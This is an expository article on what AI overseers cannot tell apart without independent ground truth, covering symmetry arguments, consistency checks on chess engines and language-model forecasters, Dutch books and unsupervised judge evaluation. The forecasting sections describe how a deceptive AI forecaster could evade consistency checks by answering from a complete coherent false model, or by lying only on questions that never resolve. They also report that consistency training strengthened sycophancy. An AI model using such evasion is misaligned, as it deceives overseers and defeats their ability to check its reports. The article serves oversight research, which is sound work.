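# Symmetry Arguments for What an Overseer Cannot Distinguish Without Independent Ground Truth

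## What an indistinguishability argument is

An indistinguishability argument is a proof that nobody can answer a certain question from a certain body of evidence. It describes two situations that produce the same evidence but have different correct answers. Statisticians and computer scientists use such arguments to prove that certain tasks are impossible. In AI safety, the arguments apply to oversight, which means judging whether an AI system's answers or actions are right. The overseer, which may be a person, group or program, often has little evidence besides the answers of that system or other systems, and those answers can agree with one another and all be wrong.

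A hiker who wants to know whether the lake ahead lies to the north faces the same difficulty if the factory may have painted the south-pointing end of the compass needle red by mistake. The hiker is the overseer, and the evidence, meaning everything the overseer observes, consists of compass readings. The ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the compasses. The hiker can run consistency tests, which compare readings only with one another or with the rules of geometry. For example, three compasses from the same batch should agree, and the angles of the triangle formed by three landmarks should add up to 180 degrees. These tests can reveal a sticking needle, but they can't reveal that the factory painted the whole batch wrongly, because every bearing would then be off by exactly half a turn and the differences between bearings would stay the same. The hiker can detect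 that error by checking the compass against the direction of sunrise.

### The argument in steps

Let s be a situation, E(s) the evidence it produces, and A(s) the correct answer in it. In situation s₀, the paint is correct and the lake is to the north. In situation s₁, the paint is reversed and the whole landscape is rotated 180° around the hiker, so the lake is to the south.

1. Both situations produce the same evidence: E(s₀) = E(s₁).
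2. The correct answers differ: A(s₀) ≠ A(s₁).
3. Any rule for answering takes the evidence as its input, so it gives one answer for both situations.
4. That answer is wrong in at least one of them.

This holds for any rule, however clever. A consistency test, for example, is a function of the evidence, so it gives the same result in s₀ and s₁. The argument does not rule out that the overseer is right today. A hiker who knows that the factory mispaints one batch in a thousand will trust the paint and seldom err, but the factory's record is information from outside the compasses. Resisting the argument requires an observation that differs between the two situations, or a reason to think that one of them hardly ever occurs.

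A symmetry is a transformation T of situations with E(T(s)) = E(s) for every situation s, so the overseer cannot tell s from T(s). If T also changes the correct answer, every situation belongs to such a pair. Many of the symmetries that matter for oversight are relabelings, which swap names throughout, such as "north" and "south" on a compass or "right" and "wrong" in the verdicts of every judge on a panel.

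### How often the overseer must err

Evidence is usually noisy, so each situation yields a probability distribution over observations, P₀ or P₁. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In *Lecture 21*, notes for a course on learning theory, Krishnamurthy (2017) proves that the lowest possible probability of error on a yes/no question with equal prior odds is (1 − TV)/2.

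To prove this, let R be the set of observations on which the overseer answers "s₁". The overseer errs with probability P₀(R) in s₀ and with probability 1 − P₁(R) in s₁. The average of the two is (1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)])/2. The best choice of R maximizes the bracket, and that maximum is TV. Randomizing does not help, because a randomized rule is a mixture of fixed ones.

When TV = 0, the least error is 1/2, so the overseer can do no better than guess without looking. To do better, the overseer needs an anchor, which is outside evidence or an outside assumption that the symmetry changes. Suppose an anchor reveals the true situation with probability q and otherwise shows a blank. The two distributions share the blank, with weight 1 − q, and do not overlap elsewhere, so TV = q and the least error is (1 − q)/2. That is 40% at q = 0.2 and 5% at q = 0.9. A one-sided anchor, such as an alarm that sounds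 with probability q in s₁ and never in s₀, gives the same least error. With n independent anchors, the least error falls to (1 − q)ⁿ/2, so at q = 0.1 it takes 22 anchors to get below 5%.

### Symmetry, lost information and hard computation

The word "indistinguishable" covers conditions that need different remedies. The compass is a case of exact symmetry. The swap is reversible and pairs every situation with another, and no number of perfectly accurate readings would reveal it.

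Loss of information is a looser condition. It requires only that different situations produce the same observation, not that a single transformation connect them all. Someone who hears only the total of two dice can work out the roll if the total is 2, but a total of 7 leaves six possible rolls. A camera pointed at a diamond in a vault loses information if a photograph placed in front of the lens would produce the same picture. A second camera or a finer instrument may supply the missing information.

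With computational indistinguishability, the evidence contains the difference, but the overseer cannot feasibly find it. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of, say, 128 bits into a string of a million bits. It can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and real coin tosses is almost exactly 1, and an overseer with unlimited computing time would almost never mistake one for the other. Yet if the generator is secure, no program that finishes in reasonable time can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. A better algorithm or a leaked seed can make the difference detectable, but no algorithm can detect a difference hidden by an exact symmetry.

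### Sudoku as the model case

A Sudoku solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The rules require certain cells to differ, but no rule depends on which digit is which. *Sudoku Squares and Chromatic Polynomials* (Herzberg and Murty, 2007) therefore treats the puzzle as a coloring problem. Each of the 81 cells is a point joined to 20 others, and joined points must have different colors, chosen from nine. Permuting the colors of a valid coloring gives another valid coloring. The nine digits have 9! = 362,880 permutations, so each finished grid belongs to a family of 362,880 grids that satisfy every rule. This family is the grid's orbit under relabeling. An orbit is the set of all situations that can be reached from one another by applying the symmetries.

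An overseer receives a finished Sudoku grid written in nine unfamiliar signs and must work out which sign stands for which digit. The rules are a strict consistency test, since only about 6.67 × 10²¹ of the 9⁸¹ ways to fill the grid pass, or roughly three in 10⁵⁶. But the test can't show which sign stands for which digit, because the grids in an orbit, which differ only by a relabeling of the signs, either all pass or all fail.

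Sudoku clues act as anchors because they rule out some relabelings of the digits. Exchanging 5 and 6, for example, would change a printed 5. Herzberg and Murty prove that the clues of a puzzle with a unique solution must show at least eight different digits. If they show only seven, the solver can exchange the two missing digits throughout the finished grid and get a second solution that fits all the clues. In general, (9 − d)! relabelings leave clues with d different digits unchanged. That is 24 for five digits, 2 for seven, and 1 for eight, since the ninth digit follows by elimination.

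Eight clues with different digits fix the labels but not the grid. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, proved by a computer search of about 800 processor-years that a unique solution needs at least 17 clues. The additional clues remove another kind of ambiguity. For example, a solution may contain four cells at the corners of a rectangle that read a, b in one row and b, a in the other. If the two columns run through the same boxes, swapping a and b in just those cells gives another valid grid, so at least one of the four must be a clue.

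### How large an anchor must be

Suppose an overseer wants to identify one member of an orbit of size k. Each yes/no answer splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and the larger group holds at least half of them. In the worst case, at least k/2ᵇ candidates remain after b answers, so certainty requires 2ᵇ ≥ k, or at least log₂ k bits of outside information. For the 362,880 relabelings, log₂ k is about 18.5, so the overseer needs 19 yes/no answers. Fano's inequality applies to an overseer who only needs to be right most of the time. As Balakrishnan and Tong (2020) state it in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, evidence that carries I bits about which of k equally likely situations holds leaves an error probability of at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ k. Nine bits about the Sudoku signs, roughly half of what certainty requires, leave an error probability of at least 45%.

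*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) applies the same count to systems in which a neural network reads symbols and fixed logical rules constrain the readings. If k readings satisfy the rules and there are r possible labels, one request for a correct label yields at most log₂ r bits, so the overseer needs at least log₂ k / log₂ r requests. In one example, a network assigns the digits 0 to 3 to four items, under the rules that the first and last sum to 3 and the middle two sum to 3. Eight assignments qualify, the bound is two requests, and two suffice. The bound can also be too low. For the Sudoku signs it is six requests, but eight are necessary, because each answer rules out a digit for the later ones, which then provide less information. Six answers distinguish at most 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 60,480 cases, which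 is fewer than the number of possible readings.

A search that only tests swaps of two labels can miss symmetries. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three items and the labels 0, 1 and 2, where each label must be one more than the label before it, and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, so the search finds no symmetry, but moving every label up by one satisfies all the rules. Knowing one item's correct label resolves the ambiguity. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, stresses that a problem without symmetries can still have more than one answer, because two readings can both satisfy the rules even if no relabeling that preserves all valid readings connects them.

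Xu also found that trained networks make few of the mix-ups that the theory allows. In arithmetic tasks on handwritten digits, networks got a correct result from misread digits in 94 cases, all at the one target that involves multiplying by zero, where the other factor can be anything. The theory allowed mix-ups at twelve other targets, but none occurred there. An indistinguishability argument therefore shows which wrong answers the evidence would fail to expose, but not how often a system will give them.

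Orbits of individual symbols indicate which tasks a network could learn from rules alone. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Learning*, trained networks to read symbols with no labels, using a program that checks whether a set of readings obeys the rules. They take all the permutations of symbols that never change the program's verdict and sort the symbols into orbits. A symbol alone in its orbit is learnable in principle. The combined frequency of all the other symbols is a worst-case error that no quantity of data removes. For Sudoku, where all nine digits share one orbit, the worst case is 100%. A learner that picked a relabeling at random would read one digit in nine correctly on average. (Jia and colleagues call this quantity the average error, but their formula gives 1/9 for Sudoku and 1 for addition, so it must be the average accuracy.)

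For addition the worst case is 0%, because every relabeling makes some true sum false. Exchanging 0 and 1, for example, turns 0 + 0 = 0 into 1 + 1 = 1. A favorable orbit makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. Using only the addition rule, one version of the method learned to read decimal digits with 98.28% accuracy, while another reached only 48.80%. A different problem arises in chess, where a queen can make every move of a rook or a bishop, so a network can read all three as queens without breaking a rule. Jia and colleagues prevented this by supplying the natural frequencies of the pieces, and reached 95.15% accuracy with six kinds of piece. The frequencies rule out the wrong reading because it would change them. They couldn't distinguish the digits in Sudoku, where each digit fills nine cells of every finished grid.

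### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More observations don't help if a transformation leaves each one unchanged, because it also leaves any list of them unchanged, however long. If P₀ = P₁, then n independent observations also have the same distribution in both situations, so TV stays at 0 and the error at 1/2 for every n. If P₀ and P₁ differed even slightly, enough independent observations would overcome the noise and drive the error toward zero.

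Xu and Kanan (2026) demonstrate this for unlabelled correspondences in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. Two observers judge how alike the same N colors are. A researcher who has only the two tables of dissimilarities, without the color names, tries to match the colors across the tables by finding the matching under which the tables agree best. If a permutation of the colors leaves every dissimilarity in the first table unchanged, applying it before any proposed matching only reorders the terms of the sum that measures disagreement, so the score stays the same. The researcher can therefore recover the matching at best up to such permutations, regardless of sample size or search method.

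Nine hues spaced evenly around a color circle have this defect, because rotating the circle preserves all distances. Adding hues on the same circle did not fix this at any size from 6 to 72. Restarting the search 64 times as often only reduced the average displacement of the matches on a simulated ring from 0.638 to 0.623, while the search matched nine irregularly placed points correctly at every number of restarts. Varying the saturation and brightness of the colors did break the symmetry. Xu and Kanan then tested this fix on 93 internal representations from 12 vision models, splitting the units of each in half so that they knew the correct matching. Catastrophic failures, in which a large part of the set lands far from its proper place, fell from 75% with the evenly spaced hues to 2% with nine colors chosen to avoid symmetry. Nine colors drawn at random gave 15%.

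Given enough restarts, the search recovered the correct matching every time from human judgments of the evenly spaced set. People do not perceive the nine hues as evenly spaced, so a rotation that barely changes the dissimilarities on the idealized circle changes them considerably in human judgments. The researchers' model of color had a symmetry that the human judgments lacked.

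## Checking a forecaster or a chess engine against its own answers

An overseer can test a single system without an answer key by asking it related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. A forecaster that gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it has made a mistake, whoever wins. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method for systems whose answers people cannot grade. The overseer chooses questions whose correct answers must satisfy a known constraint, then searches for cases where the system's answers violate it. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

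### Equivalent chess positions

Chess engines play far better than people, yet the rules of chess imply equalities that a beginner can verify. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four checks:

- Exchanging the positions of White and Black gives an equivalent position.
- On a board without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
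- If a player has only one legal move, making it does not change either side's prospects.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave its evaluation almost unchanged.

| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
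| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |

Severe failures were rare. In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to make the inconsistency worse, found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

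An engine that rates every position as a draw would pass all four checks. An engine that perfectly analyzes a game with the same moves as chess, but in which the checkmated player wins, would also pass. Many of its ratings would be reversed, but they would be consistent with one another under every rotation, exchange and forced move. The overseer could expose this engine by having it play real games of chess, which it would lose.

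### Related forecasts

Nobody knows the correct answer to a forecasting question until later. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts that had to satisfy one of four consistency rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and paraphrases of a question must get the same answer. Forecasts of a sports record for successive years must never get worse. Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A). On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's violations exceeded 0.2 in 11% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the paraphrase tests, 16% of the record tests and 59% of the Bayes tests. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations.

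In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks. One requires that P(A) × P(B|A) equal P(A and B), and another that P(A) + P(B) equal P(A or B) + P(A and B). To compare violations of different rules, they treated the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. A set of forecasts failed if this profit was at least as large as the profit a trader could guarantee against a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. On questions from prediction platforms, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 41% of the conditional checks.

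Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters with fewer negation errors were, if anything, less accurate on the news questions. For all ten checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, or 0.85 and 0.66 with a second, statistical measure of inconsistency. Part of this correlation reflects general ability, since error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated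 with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38.

Newer models show the same pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. The profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but both measures ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would inflate their measured accuracy. In further tests of one model, irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts less coherent.

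These correlations come from systems that had no known reason to mislead anyone. In such systems, confusion causes both inconsistency and error, so inconsistency is a useful sign of error. A system that gives false answers on purpose need not be confused, so its false answers may be consistent with each other.

### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example. Someone who assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation will pay 51 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the statement is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. Together, the tickets cost $1.02 and pay exactly $1.

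A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields every forecast. Bruno de Finetti showed that forecasts for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book can be made against them.

A bettor cannot guarantee a profit against coherent forecasts. Suppose the bettor stakes b on an event at the forecaster's probability p, gaining b(1 − p) if the event happens and losing bp if it does not. If all the forecasts come from one distribution, the expected gain under that distribution is p × b(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = 0 for every bet, and therefore for every combination of bets. A combination with zero expected gain cannot make a profit in every outcome.

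For the other direction, we can treat the forecasts for n events as a point in n-dimensional space, and each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they form a convex set. If the forecast point lies outside this set, a hyperplane separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

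Andrews and Sarkar find the best stakes with a linear program, a standard optimization method that needs no outcomes. One model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third of a dollar on each of the two narrow ranges and a third against the wide one gains about 1.1 cents whatever happens.

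The converse of the Dutch book theorem, that coherent forecasts are safe from a guaranteed loss, limits what an overseer can detect. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes the Dutch book test cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers, so checking more rules of probability gains nothing. Passing is also little evidence of accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

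### An honest and a deceptive forecaster

Suppose the overseer asks about two events in the coming spring, a flood and a dam failure. One forecaster reports its real estimates. Another has the same estimates but wants to hide the dam's weakness, so it answers as if failure were ten times less likely under all conditions. A third lies only about the overall chance of failure.

| Question | Honest | Complete false model | Single lie |
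|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Failure if there is a flood | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Failure if there is no flood | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Flood and failure | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Failure | 26% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| No failure | 74% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The forecaster with the single lie passes the negation check, since 2.6% and 97.4% add up to 100%. But it gives a flood with a dam failure a higher probability (20%) than a dam failure (2.6%). A bettor can buy a $1 ticket on failure for 2.6 cents and sell one on flood and failure for 20 cents. This brings in 17.4 cents at no risk, because the first ticket pays out whenever the second does.

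The forecaster with the complete false model passes every check. Its chance of failure, for example, is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%, as it should be. An honest forecaster with good reason to think the dam is sound would give exactly the same answers. Further questions about the flood and the dam therefore would not tell the overseer whether the forecaster is honest and the dam sound, or the forecaster deceptive and the dam weak.

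Some of the false models are relabelings. A forecaster that swaps "fails" and "holds" in all its answers would report a 74% chance of failure and remain coherent. But there are far more false models than there are relabelings of a Sudoku grid. Two events have four possible outcomes, whose probabilities must sum to one, so a coherent forecaster can set three numbers freely. With ten logically independent events, there are 1,024 outcomes and it can set 1,023 numbers freely.

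### Whether many questions make lying too costly

One reply is that an honest system only has to report what it knows, while a dishonest one also has to keep its false answers consistent. With enough questions, that might become too difficult. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could detect dishonest models if truthful answers are easier to keep consistent.

The reply holds for a liar who improvises and so must work out the consequences of each lie, remember them and guess which questions will come next. The single lie about the dam fails at the first unexpected question about floods. The overseer can make improvising harder by asking each question in a separate session. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B often gave incoherent forecasts when Andrews and Sarkar asked it the 14 questions about a stock one at a time, but the incoherence almost vanished when the model saw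 all 14 together.

Honest systems also contradict themselves, which weakens the test even against an improviser. If a system fails half of its negation checks through confusion, as o1-mini did, a few contradictions caused by lying will not stand out.

The reply fails for a liar who answers from one complete false model of the world. This liar changes a premise, such as the strength of the dam's concrete, and reasons correctly from there. It can then work out the answer to an unexpected question as easily as an honest forecaster could. Copies of the system in separate sessions agree without communicating because they start from the same premise. Building the false model takes work, but the liar does it only once, however many questions follow.

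Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *Believe It or Not* that developers can build systems that answer this way. They wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which some false statement was true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents set in each world. The trained models applied the false statement in indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and mostly kept to it through a four-turn debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

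Models that were only given a prompt asserting the false statement often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training makes such prompts more effective, but that the models still abandon the false statements when a user pushes back over several turns.

Even the trained models were inconsistent about statements that contradict basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A lie with many consequences requires more supporting falsehoods, and cross-questions can expose the missing ones. The experiment is only indirect evidence about lying, because the training may have changed what the models took to be true. It shows that a system can defend a set of connected falsehoods, but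 not that a system that knows the truth would construct one by itself.

Cross-questions are more effective when they involve something the overseer already knows, such as last month's rainfall or the date of the dam's last inspection. To stay consistent, the false model must then agree with that fact and everything that follows from it. But a careful liar will choose a false model that fits all the facts the overseer is likely to know.

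### Training a system to be consistent

Since consistency checks need no answer key, developers can also train systems to pass them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*, but warn that a system may learn to pass in useless ways, such as answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training on correct answers or rewards. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

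Making forecasts coherent guarantees some improvement, but often a tiny one. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome. If a forecaster gives 60% to the dam's failure and 50% to its survival, changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of the two squared errors from 0.410 to 0.405 if the dam fails, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it holds. The guarantee covers only the total, so a single forecast can still get worse, as the forecast of failure does if the dam fails. Predd and colleagues also proved that no other set of forecasts beats a coherent one in every outcome, so any further comparison between forecasts depends on the actual outcome.

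Experimental results fit this argument. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusts a model's forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from violations of a chosen consistency check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did better by training on outcomes as well. Their system generates related questions and obtains a forecast and written reasoning for each from GPT-5.1. A smaller model, trained on both consistency and the Brier score of resolved questions, then revises the forecasts together. Consistency violations fell by 82–90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language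 model that reconciled the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Without the written reasoning, the trained system improved the score by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on the evidence behind the forecasts.

Training on outcomes alone does not reliably produce coherence either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict events. Its violations, by the trading measure, fell by 75% on questions that join two events with "and" but rose by 46% on negations.

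Consistency training may also favor the wrong kind of fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately given various flaws. The training reduced some brittle faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task's reward, but strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Penalizing contradictions discourages improvised lies but not lies that belong to a complete, consistent false account.

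### Questions that resolve

Independent ground truth for a forecaster comes from questions whose answers later become known. To score the forecasts, the overseer needs a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real estimate. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = q.

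If the true chance of the dam's failure is 26%, the honest forecaster's expected score is 0.192 and the deceptive one's is 0.247. A single dam is a weak test because there is a 74% chance that it holds, in which case the deceptive forecaster scores better. With 20 similar dams whose failures are independent, the honest forecaster has about a 92% chance of scoring better overall. The overseer therefore needs many resolved questions on which the deceptive forecaster would lie in the same way.

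ForecastBench, a public benchmark, collects such questions continuously. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it takes them from prediction markets and databases of economic, financial and conflict data, and adjusts scores for difficulty. By July 2026, AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

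Some questions resolve too late to help, or never resolve. Andrews and Sarkar measured the coherence of forecasts for stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The overseer can run these tests immediately but must wait to learn whether the forecasts were accurate. Once engineers reinforce a dam, nobody can observe whether it would have failed without the work. A warning can also change the outcome. If an honest forecast of a 26% chance of failure leads officials to strengthen the dam and it holds, a forecaster who called it safe scores better than the honest one.

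A good record on resolved questions places only weak logical limits on the answers to other questions. If an unresolved event can happen only when a resolved one does, its probability cannot exceed that of the resolved event, and is zero if the resolved event does not occur. If the two are logically independent, any answer to the unresolved question is coherent. A forecaster that can tell which questions will resolve could answer those honestly and the rest from a false model. The overseer can make this risky by mixing in questions that only look unresolvable, such as ones about past events whose outcomes are secret, but can hardly disguise a question about the year 2100 as one that will resolve soon. Even for honest forecasters, it is an open question whether accuracy on well-specified questions extends to vague, long-range ones such as when human-level AI will arrive, as *Artificial General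 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes.

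## Grading a panel of judges without an answer key

An overseer who has several judges but no answer key can compare their votes on the same items to try to estimate both the right answers and each judge's accuracy. The judges may be doctors reading scans, or language models deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate observers' error rates from conflicting entries in patients' records, even when nobody knows the true entry.

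One method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and calculates how often each judge departs from them. It then recalculates how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that judges err independently, so once the true class y of an item is fixed, one judge's vote gives no information about another's. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes this assumption as P(v₁, …, v_M | y) = P(v₁ | y) × … × P(v_M | y), where vᵢ is the vote of judge i.

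### Two scorecards for the same votes

Suppose three independent judges sort items into classes A and B, and 30% of the items are A. The judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, in both classes. All three vote A if the item is A and they are all right, or if it is B and they are all wrong. The probability is

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1512 + 0.0042 = 0.1554.

Now suppose instead that 70% of the items are A and the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The probability of three votes for A is

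0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0042 + 0.1512 = 0.1554.

The same two terms appear in the opposite order. This happens for all eight patterns of votes:

| Votes | Term for A items (B items after the swap) | Term for B items (A items after the swap) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | 0.1512 | 0.0042 | 0.1554 |
| A A B | 0.0648 | 0.0098 | 0.0746 |
| A B A | 0.0378 | 0.0168 | 0.0546 |
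| B A A | 0.0168 | 0.0378 | 0.0546 |
| A B B | 0.0162 | 0.0392 | 0.0554 |
| B A B | 0.0072 | 0.0882 | 0.0954 |
| B B A | 0.0042 | 0.1512 | 0.1554 |
| B B B | 0.0018 | 0.3528 | 0.3546 |

The two accounts predict the same votes, so no number of votes can favor one of them. But they give opposite answers. If all three judges vote A, the probability that the item is A is 97.3% (0.1512/0.1554) on the first account and 2.7% on the second. Dawid and Skene's procedure usually finds the first account if it starts from the majority's answers, and it finds the second if it starts from the opposite answers.

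Statisticians call this label swapping. It is the Sudoku relabeling again, with classes in place of digits. The probability of a pattern of votes is a sum with one term per class, and renaming the classes only reorders the terms. With r classes there are r! equivalent accounts, as Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) note in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. If a judge can answer "first", "second" or "tie", there are three classes and therefore six equivalent accounts.

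### What agreement rates determine

Apart from the swap, the votes of independent judges contain a surprising amount of information. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Rearranging gives 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). With three judges there are three such equations, which combine to

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

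In the example, the three pairs of judges agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items. The right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first judge's accuracy is either 90% or 10%. Choosing a sign for one judge fixes the signs for the others.

Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues introduced equations of this kind, known as agreement equations, in 2014. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, point out that the solution for independent judges fails when a judge's accuracy differs between classes. Suppose half the items are A, and two judges each independently misclassify 40% of the A items but no B items. Each errs on 20% of all items, so multiplying the overall rates predicts that both err on 4%, but they both err on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%.

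The remedy is to use all eight vote patterns and allow each judge a separate accuracy for each class. This gives seven unknowns (the base rate and six accuracies) and seven independent frequencies, since the eight frequencies must sum to one. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that the equations have exactly two solutions, the true one and its mirror image. Two judges are too few because they give five unknowns and only three independent frequencies. Three can also be too few in special cases, for example if one judge votes at random, because that judge's votes provide no information about the other two.

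*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) extends the idea to larger panels. It ranks the judges by how strongly their votes vary together, without using any correct answers. The two accounts related by the swap rank the judges in opposite orders.

Sometimes the equations give an impossible accuracy, which means their assumptions are false. If one judge agrees with each of two others on 80% of items and those two agree with each other on 62%, the formula gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.36/0.24 = 1.5, which would require an accuracy of 111%. But judges can also share errors without producing an impossible number.

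### The logic of possible evaluations

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, drops the assumption of independence and asks only which scores are arithmetically possible. If one judge labels ten items "a" or "b", an evaluation of that judge consists of three numbers: how many items are really a, how many of those the judge labeled correctly, and how many of the b items the judge labeled correctly. Before the overseer sees any of the judge's labels, 11 × 12 × 13 / 6 = 286 evaluations are possible.

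Suppose the judge answered "a" four times and "b" six times. The judge can't have more than four correct a's or six correct b's, which leaves 210 evaluations. Another rule, which Corrada-Emmanuel calls an axiom, is that on every test, each "a" answer is either a correct answer to an a item or a wrong answer to a b item. For example, the judge can't have three correct a's and one correct b on a test with seven a items. If only one "b" answer is correct, the other five were given to a items, which leaves only two a items that the judge could have labeled correctly. Under the axiom, the number of correct a's (0 to 4) and the number of correct b's (0 to 6) together determine the number of a items in the answer key, so 5 × 7 = 35 evaluations remain.

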